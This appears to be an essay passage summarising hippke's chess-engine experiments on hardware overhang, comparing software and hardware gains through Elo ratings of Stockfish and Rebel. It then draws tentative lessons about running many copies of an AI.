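A forum user called hippke had already tested a new chess program at the speeds of older computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, slower versions of it, and several older programs. A later post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, describes the basic step, in which Stockfish plays a copy of itself that has half as much time.

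Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 when running at 68 million instructions a second. Intel's 100 MHz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994, could run about 70 million. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Desktop computers could therefore have run a world-champion program three years before Deep Blue's win, but nobody had the software. By hippke's estimate, the overhang at its largest was slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times the computing power. It was smaller on the slowest machines, where no program can search very much.

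hippke (2021) ran the opposite test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, playing Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against Stockfish 13 on a modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none. This result implies that about 200 times as much computing power raised Rebel's rating by only 274 points, from 2415 on a 1994 Pentium to about 2689. Stockfish was 941 points ahead on the same server, so better software accounted for 77% of the total gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server.

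These results also allow a rough comparison of the same software step with and without the extra hardware. On mid-1990s desktops, Stockfish 8 would have been about 435 Elo points ahead of Rebel (2850 against 2415). On modern machines its lead is about 710 (3400 against 2689). The figures come from different rating lists and machines that don't match exactly, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but they suggest that waiting for better hardware increased the software step by less than a factor of two.

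The effect on the number of copies was far greater. In another test, hippke found that Rebel needed to search 16 million positions per move to match Stockfish 13 searching 20,000. A computer that could run one copy of Rebel at that strength could in principle run 800 equally strong copies of Stockfish.

Over a shorter period, Stockfish showed little sign of adaptation to bigger computers. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. When hippke instead reduced Stockfish 13's computing power, the two were equal after a cut of about 27-fold. The ratios are close, although the second comes from only ten games.

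Extra hardware also brings diminishing returns in chess. In the discussion of Christiano's post, hippke estimated that doubling the computing power adds 300 rating points on a very slow machine, about 70 in the range where programs usually operate, and 30 after about ten doublings. If general intelligence behaves similarly, owners with a lot of spare computing power would gain more by running more copies of an AI than by making one copy more powerful.

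Progress in computer chess may have been unusually gradual. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that people choose chess for such studies because it has a long, steady record, and that this way of choosing excludes problems solved by a single breakthrough. Conventional chess programs also don't need the large training runs that modern AI does. Another commenter described the Go program KataGo, whose trained network plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core without searching ahead. Older Go programs can't reach that level even on large clusters. Computers from twenty years earlier might have run a strong Go program with the finished network, but they couldn't realistically have trained it, so a programmer who had thought of the method would still have had to wait for better hardware.
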